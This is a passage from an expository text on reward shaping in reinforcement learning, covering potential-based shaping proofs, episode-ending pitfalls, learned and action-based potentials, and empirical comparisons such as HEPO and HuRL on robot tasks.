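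In their first experiment, 39 people recruited online saw dogs make single moves in a yard of nine tiles, four of them flowerbeds, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The participants also said which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The result held up in a follow-up with 80 people, half of whom could respond only with words, such as praise and scolding, and half only with physical rewards and punishments.

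The participants fell mainly into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the flowerbeds. The second pattern is much like what Booth's participants did when they ranked states, and it lets an agent collect especially high rewards by walking back and forth.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether people stop rewarding each step once a dog has learned the route, as Skinner did with his pigeon. Over seven days of perfect performance by a simulated dog, people reduced the rewards for intermediate steps but did not eliminate them. By the end, the total reward for one long loop through the flowerbeds was no longer clearly above zero.

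In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned from the feedback. Some used ordinary reinforcement learning, and others treated each response as evidence about which route the teacher had in mind. In the first of these experiments, with 180 teachers, both types learned to stay on the path, but only dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The others kept collecting rewards outside. Their teachers could see this but did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than other teachers did. Cutting them could have worked, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished stepping into the flowerbeds or walking backwards, eventually taught every type of dog.

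Most of these teachers had no training in reinforcement learning, whereas Booth's participants did, which suggests that knowing the theory is not enough to break the habit. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for *inverse reward design*, in which the algorithm treats a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants instead of maximising it literally. In Ho's yard, a learner could do something similar by weighing all 2,592 policies the teacher might have had in mind, but most real tasks have far too many policies to list.

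## When can a bonus be added without changing the best behaviour?

A bonus for progress is safe if the agent has to pay it back whenever it loses the progress. To arrange this, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, as a guess of how good the state is. The shaping reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward F is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that R + F has the same optimal policies as the original reward R. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds however poorly the designer guesses the potentials.

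Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. Someone who walks around a hill and returns to the start has climbed as far as they have descended, so they would earn nothing if they were paid for each metre up and charged the same amount for each metre down.

### Repairing the loop

In Klassen's example with four states and a goal, a bonus of 3 for every step forward made it worthwhile to step back and forth for ever. In the same slides on Ng and colleagues, Klassen repairs the example by giving the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. Without discounting, the rewards are:

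| Move | Task reward | With the fixed bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A step forward still earns as much as it did with the fixed bonus, but a step back now subtracts the 3 that the step forward added. A loop therefore has a total reward of −2, as it did without any bonus. The direct route to the goal earns 106 instead of 97. The extra 9 is the difference in potential between the goal and the first state, and every other route between them gets the same 9, however many detours it includes.

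The discount factor in the formula makes the shaping rewards cancel for a discounting agent too. At γ = 0.99, moving from the first state to the second earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Moving back earns −3 one step later, which is discounted to −2.97. An agent that loops forever between these two states therefore has a return of −100, the same as under the task reward alone, compared with 51 under the fixed bonus.

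### Every policy loses the same amount

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*, because everything between the two ends collapses. If the task goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some bounds, then the first term shrinks to zero and

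shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. The ranking of policies and the gaps between their expected returns therefore stay the same. Switching policies can't raise the shaped return while lowering the task return, so the two rewards are unhackable in the sense of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

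In the twenty rooms, a designer could set the potential to 0.1 times the number of rooms already passed, from 0 in room one to 1.9 in room twenty, and set it to 0 outside the exit. Walking straight out then has a return of 0.83 and walking laps forever has a return of 0, the same as without shaping. With the fixed bonus of 0.1, these returns were 2.6 and 9.5. The potential still guides the robot, which immediately earns 0.099 for taking the correct door in room one and nothing for taking the wrong door.

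Some individual rewards can look odd. Going through the exit earns 1 but subtracts the potential of room twenty, which is 1.9, for a total of −0.9. The exit is still the better choice, because the wrong door in room twenty gives a reward of −1.9 and also sends the robot back to the start. A designer who saw the −0.9 in a log might mistakenly think the robot was being punished for success and change the reward.

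### A proof from the Bellman equation

Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues prove the theorem in another way, which is closer to what a learning algorithm does. The optimal Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. With discounting, no other set of bounded values satisfies it. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

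Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The subtracted Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action *a′*. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so Q̂ must be its optimal Q-function. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

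The same steps work for any other policy if we replace the maximum with the action the policy takes. So a policy whose shaped return is within 1 of the best is also within 1 of the best on the task itself. This matters because most agents never reach an exactly optimal policy. The proof also holds for any transition probabilities, so a designer can rely on it without knowing them.

### What can go wrong with any other bonus

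The theorem has a second half. Ng and colleagues showed that the potential-based form is also necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something further about the environment. (Multiplying the whole task reward by a positive number is harmless too, but it adds no guidance.)

Every bonus that lacks the potential-based form makes a wrong policy the best for some environment and task reward, but the same bonus may do no harm in other environments. A fixed bonus of 0.005 per forward move in the twenty rooms is not potential-based, yet walking straight out remains the best policy because the bonus is below the limit of about 0.011. If the reward for exiting were 0.1 instead of 1, the limit would fall to about 0.0011, and the same bonus would make walking laps the best policy.

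The reason for the second half is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from one state to another, and the bonuses add up to 5 along the first and 3 along the second. Someone can then construct a task in which the agent must choose between these routes and the task reward favours the second by 1. The agent will take the first, because its bonuses are worth 2 more. To rule this out, the bonuses must add up to the same total along every route between the same two states. We can then define Φ(*s*) as the total collected on the way to *s* from some fixed starting state, so each bonus is the difference between two potentials and is therefore potential-based.

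*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the link with landscapes exact by treating potential-based shaping as a gradient, the discrete counterpart of a slope. It also strengthens the second half of the theorem by showing that a bonus must be potential-based even if it is only required to be safe in a much smaller set of environments, rather than in every conceivable one.

The designer has more freedom when the reward only has to work in a single known environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that keep the optimal policies of a given task. For example, the designer can always penalise an action that is already inferior, such as choosing the wrong door in each of the twenty rooms, but a designer who knows which doors are wrong has little need for shaping.

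### Choosing the potential

Policy invariance holds for any potential Φ, so the designer can choose one that makes learning easy. In slides on Ng and colleagues' work, Klassen suggests approximating the optimal value function V*, the return the agent would get from each state if it acted optimally from then on. If Φ equals V* exactly, the best action in every state has a shaped Q-value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then identify the best action by its average immediate shaped reward, without working out which early decision led to a late reward.

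Following this advice doesn't always require solving the task first, because a designer can sometimes know how good a state is without knowing what to do there. In the twenty rooms, a perfect robot in room *k* needs 21 − *k* actions to get out, so V* is 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ. The designer can work this out without knowing which doors are correct. With this potential, choosing a correct door always earns exactly 0, and choosing a wrong one loses between 0.008 in room one and 0.18 in room twenty.

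Ng and colleagues tested a rougher guess on a square grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step and without discounting. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Away from the edges, random moves take the agent closer to the goal as often as they take it further away, so the average progress is about 0.8 squares per step. A goal *d* squares away, counted along the grid lines, should therefore take about *d*/0.8 steps, which suggests the potential

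Φ₀ = −d / 0.8

At a distance of 18 squares, for example, Φ₀ is −22.5. Agents with this potential learned faster than agents without shaping. Using half of Φ₀, which badly underestimates the distance, also helped.

In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential counted subgoals:

Φ₀ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where *n* is the number of subgoals already reached and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, so the agent receives a bonus of 8 per flag. It can't collect the same bonus twice, because the state includes the flags it has already picked up. This potential also sped up learning, as did a more finely tuned one.

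Potentials suit people who score states by how good they seem, as most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study did. If P25 had kept the task reward and used the same four numbers as potentials, each further drink in the state "hungry, not thirsty" would have reduced the agent's reward by 0.003 at γ = 0.99 instead of adding 0.3.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora showed that a Q-learning agent can get any benefit of potential-based shaping from better initial estimates instead. The proof compares an agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) with one that receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

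Suppose that both go through the same experiences, and let D(s, a) be the total change so far in the estimate for action *a* in state *s*. At the start D is zero for both agents. Suppose it is still the same for both when they take action *a* in state *s*, receive the task reward *r* and arrive in *s′*. Q-learning changes the estimate by a fraction of an error term. For the agent with shaping, this term is

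r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and for the agent with the head start it is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, we can take it out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both agents therefore make the same change, so D remains equal for both after this experience and, by induction, after every later one.

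The second agent's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose actions by comparing their estimates. They may take the action with the highest estimate, do so most of the time and otherwise act at random, or favour actions in proportion to how far their estimates exceed the others. Under all these rules, the two agents choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and related algorithms.

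An agent that keeps its estimates in a table therefore doesn't need shaping rewards, because the designer can enter the potentials in the table before training. Sutton and Barto suggest the initial estimates as one place to put such knowledge. An agent with a neural network has no table to fill in, so adding F to the reward may be easier. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful in continuous state spaces but did not analyse that case.

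The equivalence also explains how a potential can preserve the best policy without helping the agent learn it. If the initial estimates are below the true values, the time needed to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are above the true values, and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because when an action turns out worse than estimated, the agent moves on to one it has not yet tried. A potential that falls from room one to room twenty would leave walking out as the best policy, but the robot would at first prefer the wrong doors.

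### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end of an episode. This term vanishes in an endless task, but almost all training uses episodes that stop. The agent's actions affect where and when an episode stops, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with one decision. The agent can end the episode in state A, which has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in state B, which has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for A and 100 + 10γ for B, where γ is the discount factor. The shaped reward for A is larger whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, so at any ordinary discount factor the agent chooses A, even though its task reward is 0.

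The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move, but this does not work because the sum of the shaping rewards still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also choose.

The rule also applies to time limits. If a limit stops an episode in the middle of a corridor, the potential of that spot must count as zero then, although it can keep its usual value whenever the agent passes through. Grześ points out that the original theorem did not settle this. Ng and colleagues covered the shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, where the agent takes no actions, but not the goal's potential, which affects the reward for entering it.

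If there is no discounting and every episode ends in a goal, all goals can share the same non-zero potential, because the leftover is then a constant. This is why the potential of 9 at Klassen's goal did no harm. With discounting, even a shared non-zero potential can change the best behaviour, because its weight γᴺ depends on how long the episode lasts.

The leftover also explains why adding the same reward *c* at every step is harmless in an endless task but can change the best policy when episodes end. The addition is potential-based shaping with

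Φ(s) = −c / (1 − γ)

in every state, as one can check by putting it into the formula. For *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −100 everywhere, and the leftover is −100γᴺ, a penalty that shrinks the longer the agent keeps going. For *c* = −1, the leftover is a bonus of 100γᴺ, which is largest if the episode ends at once.

### Leaving out the discount factor

Rewarding the plain increase in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), seems natural and is an easy mistake to make. If γ = 1 it is correct. Otherwise we can split it into two parts:

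Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping and cannot change the best policy. The rest is an extra reward for being in states with a high potential. Over an endless episode, the plain differences add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays forever in a state with a potential of 0.9 collects an extra reward of 0.009 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9. A designer could easily dismiss this reward because it is only 1% of the potential per step.

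Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole. The potential is the robot's progress from 0 to 1, and holding the peg above the hole counts as 0.9. A successful push earns a task reward of 1 and brings the progress to 1. After a failed push, the peg rolls off the table and the progress drops to 0 for good. Based on the task reward alone, the robot should push even if it has only a small chance of success, since waiting earns nothing.

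With the plain difference, waiting earns 0, a successful push earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and a failed push loses 0.9. The robot therefore pushes only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time, so one that is still learning may never try. With the discount factor in place, waiting loses 0.009 per step, or 0.9 in total. A failed push loses the same amount, so pushing is never worse than waiting.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derived the same unwanted term and called its effect a "semantic trap". They trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people at work to estimate a task's progress from camera images. They then used this estimate as the potential when training real robots on tasks such as insertion and assembly.

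On three of these tasks, the robots succeeded in 85.0% of attempts with the policy-invariant reward and in 41.3% without it. Removing any other tested component lowered success by at most 22.5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues report that without the policy-invariant form, the robots reached "good-enough" states and stayed there, as the derivation predicts. A dense reward without that form may even have been worse than no dense reward. In a separate comparison on all eight real-robot tasks, training on a sparse reward led to 68.0% success, though with a different learning method.

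However, the guarantee in *Robo-Dopamine* applies to a task reward based on the model's own estimate of progress. To avoid needing a person to watch the robot, the system gives a reward of 1 when this estimate reaches 0.95. Shaping then preserves the best policy for earning that reward, which the robot also receives if it finds a pose the model wrongly scores as success. To reduce this risk, Tan and colleagues propose an optional check that gives less weight to the estimate when two ways of calculating it disagree. The proof also assumes that episodes never end. If an episode stops with progress near 1, the program has to set the final potential to zero for the result to hold exactly.

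### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns, or let a program estimate it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives this, provided that the program takes each potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here *t* is the time at which the agent arrived in *s*, and *t′* the time at which it arrives in *s′*. The sum then telescopes as before, because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent enters, and an update lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves. The program must still subtract 5. If it looks up the current value and subtracts 3, the agent keeps an extra reward of 2, and a pattern of such errors could reward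 some detours.

The proof shows that an agent can converge even if the potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had believed. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with random potentials that never stopped changing. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes, because initial estimates cannot contain information that arrives later. A changing potential can keep influencing what an agent explores throughout training, rather than only giving it a head start as a fixed potential does.

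When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker. Potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one the agents reach. A non-zero potential at the end of a game can also create a new equilibrium. Grześ describes a game in which two agents can coordinate on an outcome with a reward of 10 or settle for one with a reward of 9, but receive −10 if they fail to coordinate. A large enough potential on the failure makes it an equilibrium too.

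### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. One extension therefore gives a potential to each action in each state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but now it lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential, which can change how the actions rank. Suppose turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth 3, and an adviser recommends turning right by giving it a potential of 5 and left a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are 2 for left and −2 for right, so an agent that picks the higher value turns left, against the advice. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back before choosing, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

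Even in this form, advice can get lost. If an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, then moving from one to the other earns 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), tried to let the expert write any bonus at all, which we can call B, and have the program find a suitable potential. While the agent learns its usual Q-values, it also learns a second value function Φ, using −B as the reward. Once that function is accurate, on average

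Φ(s, a) = −B + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B. The shaping reward is then, on average, just what the expert asked for, and it is also a difference of potentials.

Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the agent needs to add back only the initial potential, Φ₀, when choosing an action. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, no correction seems necessary, and any bonus becomes safe. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time because it found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus. An agent with the converted bonus learned faster than one with no bonus.

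The second half of Ng's theorem gives reason to doubt the claim. If the converted reward equals B on average, the agent is in effect training on R + B, and for most choices of B, there are environments where the best policy for R + B is wrong for R.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error. At each decision, the telescoping sum leaves the potential at that moment, Φₜ, so the agent has to add back Φₜ rather than Φ₀, which is right only for the first decision. The original experiments used helpful advice, so they could not expose the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid with an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent learned the best route with the corrected method but never with the original one, even when it explored more.

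The corrected method no longer helped when the advice was good, and in the small grid the agent learned more slowly than it did without advice. Because Φ is learned from −B, it becomes increasingly negative for the actions the expert recommends. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the latest value of Φ, which is more negative than the values used in earlier shaping rewards, so the net effect discourages the recommended actions.

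Behboudian and colleagues then proposed leaving the reward unchanged. The agent separately learns the long-term value of following the advice, uses it to help choose actions early on, and reduces its influence to zero as training continues. This worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid, and good advice also sped up learning in the larger grid and in pole balancing. But the researchers tuned the speed of the fade separately for each case. In the small grid, the influence faded over 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad, and a designer who doesn't know whether their advice is good couldn't choose the speed this way.

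## Does the guarantee help in practice, and what are the alternatives?

Policy invariance guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that an agent will find that policy quickly or get anywhere near it in a training run of ordinary length. For example, a potential of zero in every state satisfies the theorem, but a robot in the twenty rooms that trains with it still needs about 2.1 million actions to reach the exit. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise notes in a review of the theory that the classical results identify safe shaping but do not establish that it is beneficial.

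### A backward guess, plus three

A poor potential can be much worse than none. Suppose the designer of the twenty rooms gets the guess backwards and the potential falls by 0.1 per room, from 0 in room one to −1.9 in room twenty. Wiewiora's equivalence means that these potentials act as the robot's initial estimates. In room one, the wrong door leads back to room one, with an estimate of 0, and the correct door leads to room two, with an estimate of −0.1. The robot therefore prefers the wrong door, and nothing that happens there lowers the estimate of 0. The wrong door in each later room also leads back to room one, so the robot prefers it there too. If the robot acts at random one time in ten, it takes the correct door about one time in twenty, and the chance of twenty correct doors in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶.

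Adding 3 to the potential of every room leaves the guess just as backward, and a constant cannot change the best policy. But the initial estimates now run from 3 down to 1.1, while no true value in this task exceeds 1. Without rewards to support it, the estimate for each door gradually shrinks as the robot uses that door, so the robot moves on to doors it has tried less and searches the rooms systematically.

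These two potentials are equivalent under the theorem, yet one robot gets out and the other almost never does. Similarly, Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning.

### How a good guess saves data

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much experience a good guess can save. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimism. It adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, to keep its estimates above the true values until it has enough evidence to lower them. Even a good general-purpose method of this kind may have to visit every state at least once, because any unvisited state could hold the reward.

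Their version also receives a guess Ṽ of the optimal value of each state, and a factor β that expresses how far the guess can be trusted:

V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s)

The algorithm uses the guess, Ṽ, to cap its estimates at βṼ and to shrink the exploration bonus where the guess is low.

Suppose an agent is at a junction where going left is worth 10 and the first state on the right is worth 5. The designer guesses 4 for that state and sets β = 1.5, so the algorithm's estimate for it can never exceed 1.5 × 4 = 6. The estimate for going left stays at 10 or more because the algorithm is optimistic. After a few tries, the agent has learned where the right-hand path leads and stops taking it, even if thousands of states lie beyond. With β = 3, the limit would be 12, and the agent would have to explore the right-hand side.

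Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's *regret*, the total return it loses over T episodes by not acting optimally from the start. The leading term grows with

√(number of states not ruled out × number of actions × T)

Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode. The number of episodes needed to bring that average below a given level grows in proportion to the number of remaining states. If the guess rules out half the states, the agent can reach the same average loss in half the episodes, considering only the leading term.

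In simulated mazes, how much the guess helped depended on the layout. It helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it ruled out the other half. It helped much less when the agent started at one end, since the agent had to walk the whole corridor anyway. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning.

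These experiments used small mazes, and the researchers made each guess by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer would not have. The algorithm also doesn't add a potential to the reward. If a designer's guess for the left-hand path were so low that βṼ fell below its true value, the agent could rule out the path to the goal, whereas potential-based shaping would never make avoiding that path the better choice. The analysis explains why knowledge about a task lets an agent learn from less experience, but it does not show that putting the knowledge in a potential reduces the experience needed by as much.

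Bahrpeyma describes an older explanation by Laud and DeJong (2003), in which shaping shortens the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. In the twenty-room example, a good potential shortens the horizon from as many as twenty decisions to just one.

### Twenty-nine robot tasks

Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, a widely used robot simulator, and included walking, flying and opening a cabinet. The other twenty required two robot hands to work together. Each had a task reward, such as the distance covered or 1 for success, and a dense reward that the benchmark's engineers had written to make learning easier, which Lee and colleagues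 call the *heuristic reward*.

Five agents per task were trained with each method and compared on the task reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone generally did worse than agents trained on the heuristic reward alone. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than those trained on the heuristic reward alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

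Lee and colleagues conclude that the "optimal policy invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice", but their results do not support that wording. Contradicting the theorem would require two policies that the shaped reward and the task reward rank in opposite orders. An agent that learns slowly or stops at a mediocre policy does not contradict it.

The choice of potential also matters here. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself, so at each step the agent received

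r(t) + γh(t + 1) − h(t)

where r is the task reward and h the heuristic reward. But a reward measures what one step is worth, and a good potential estimates everything that follows. In one of the tasks, a four-legged robot earns 0.5 for each step it stays up. At γ = 0.99, staying up forever is worth 50, so a robot that trains on this reward has a lot to lose by falling. If the same 0.5 serves as the potential, a fall costs only about 0.5, and each step the robot stays up costs 0.005. A reward that taught the robot to balance has become a faint hint.

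Many of the heuristic rewards also include penalties for large motor commands, so h depends on the action as well as the state. The agent then has to add the potential back before it chooses an action. Otherwise, the term −h(t) turns a penalty of 0.1 for a violent movement into a bonus of 0.1. The guarantee still holds if the program counts the previous action as part of the state, but the formula as written doesn't do this. The experiment therefore shows that well-tuned rewards can make poor potentials, but it is weak evidence about functions chosen specifically to serve as potentials.

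### Better potentials, similar trouble

An earlier experiment used more suitable potentials. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) trained simulated robots with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous movements. For four tasks, they estimated the value of each state from recorded runs of earlier agents and used these estimates as potentials. For a fifth, in which an arm had to reach a point, they wrote the potential by hand. SAC did worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward.

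Cheng and colleagues give two reasons. First, shaping changes the size of the rewards, and algorithms like SAC are sensitive to that. In the reaching task, the arm received −1 per step until it reached the goal, and the potential rose by 100 for each metre it came closer, so moving 5 centimetres closer would have given a shaping reward of about 5. Second, the algorithm still plans as far ahead as before. A perfect potential would let the agent choose well by looking one step ahead, but the algorithm has no way to detect this.

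The first problem might be fixable. Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC's learning rate and discount factor for each task and then used the same values for the other methods, so retuning them for the shaped rewards might have recovered some of the lost performance.

Bahrpeyma reports a similar pattern for *curiosity bonuses*, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Forbes and colleagues developed several ways to stop such bonuses from changing the best policy. One subtracts every bonus from the agent's reward by the end of the episode. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with corrections of this type did no better than agents exploring without a bonus. A later method by the same group, ADOPS, changes the reward only when the bonus would make an inferior action look as good as the best one, and only enough to prevent that. It kept the benefit of curiosity, but its guarantee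 is more conditional because it relies on the agent's own estimates of which actions are inferior and assumes that training settles on stable policies.

Potential-based shaping also worked well with modern robots for Tan and colleagues, but their learned estimate of progress is much closer to a value function than a sum of bonuses and penalties is.

### Doing at least as well as the heuristic

Lee and colleagues propose giving up policy invariance for a more modest aim. If engineers have written a heuristic reward that works fairly well, a new method should produce a policy that does the task at least as well as one trained on that reward. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), looks for a policy π that will

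maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Here J is the expected return under the task reward, H the expected return under the heuristic reward, and π_H a policy that trains on the heuristic reward alone. HEPO trains both policies at once and repeats four steps:

1. Each policy runs half of the episodes.
2. The heuristic policy π_H learns from all the episodes, using only the heuristic reward h.
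3. The other policy, π, learns from the same episodes, using the reward (1 + α)r + h.
4. The program compares how well the two policies do on the task and adjusts α.

The number α is a *multiplier*, which turns the constraint into a weight on the task reward. It starts at 0, cannot go below 0 and changes by

α ← α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)]

where η is a small step size, 0.01 in the experiments. Suppose the heuristic policy opens a cabinet in 60% of attempts and π in only 40%. The bracket is −0.2, so α rises by 0.002. If the gap stayed the same for 500 rounds, α would reach 1 and the task reward would count double. Once π does better than the heuristic policy, α falls again. (The actual program smooths these changes, so its steps differ from the ones calculated here.)

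Each policy can learn from the other's episodes because the program weights each action by how likely the learning policy was to take it. HEPO therefore needs no more simulated experience than ordinary training, but it must keep two policies in memory. Lee and colleagues note that this could be a serious obstacle for large language models.

Across the 29 tasks, a HEPO run had an average 62% chance of scoring higher than a run trained on the heuristic reward alone on the same task. This metric, called probability of improvement, does not measure the size of the gain. A consistent gain is notable because the benchmark's engineers had tuned these rewards heavily, but heuristic-only training still matched or beat HEPO in more than a third of comparisons.

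HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy, as the humanoid with a gait bonus of weight 2 shows. A policy trained only on the bonus uses the slower human gait, which also has the higher total reward. If π copies that policy, the constraint holds exactly and α stays at 0. The human gait then remains the better choice, because the faster gait would score higher only if α rose above 0.6. HEPO protects the designer from doing worse than the heuristic policy, but in this case it would do no better.

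### Twelve students and a cabinet

Lee and colleagues also tested HEPO with rewards written by non-experts. They asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience in robotics and machine learning, to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. The students trained an agent, watched videos of it, looked at its learning curves and revised the reward. Half used HEPO and half used PPO, which trained on the heuristic reward alone.

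The researchers then trained new agents on all twelve final rewards with each method. This was a sensible precaution, since Booth and colleagues had found that designers tend to fit a reward to the algorithm they are using. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as one that acts at random, and 1 means it did as well as PPO with the benchmark's own reward. To limit the effect of extreme runs, the table gives the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the runs:

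| Method | Interquartile mean | Chance of beating PPO on the student's reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the student's reward | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL, which fades the heuristic out | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

With HEPO, rewards that students wrote quickly led to nearly the same performance as the carefully engineered reward. HEPO clearly outperformed PPO on nine of the twelve rewards.

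Some of the students' mistakes were small. Three rewards resembled the benchmark's but had different weights. One of these gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Two other students reversed the sign of the distance term, so the arm earned more for moving away from the cabinet.

However, part of HEPO's gain over PPO may come simply from including the task reward. HEPO's policy received the task reward for opening the cabinet as well as the students' rewards, while the PPO agents trained only on the students' rewards. The study has no group that trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, which would have settled the question. The plain sum did not help in the 29 tasks, but the heuristic rewards there were already good.

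The constraint can hardly explain any success with a reversed sign. If the heuristic policy backs away from the cabinet and never opens it, J(π_H) is 0, and every policy meets the constraint. The quality of the heuristic also still mattered. Across the twelve rewards, the average scores of PPO and HEPO had a correlation of 0.9, so HEPO tended to do better with the rewards that already worked better for PPO.

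The zeros for potential-based shaping and HuRL are striking, but both methods again used the heuristic reward instead of the estimate of long-term value they require.

### Fading the heuristic out

HuRL (Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning) is the method Cheng and colleagues developed to make use of a heuristic that potential-based shaping had wasted. The designer supplies a guess *h(s)* of the optimal value of each state. The agent then trains with the reward

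r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

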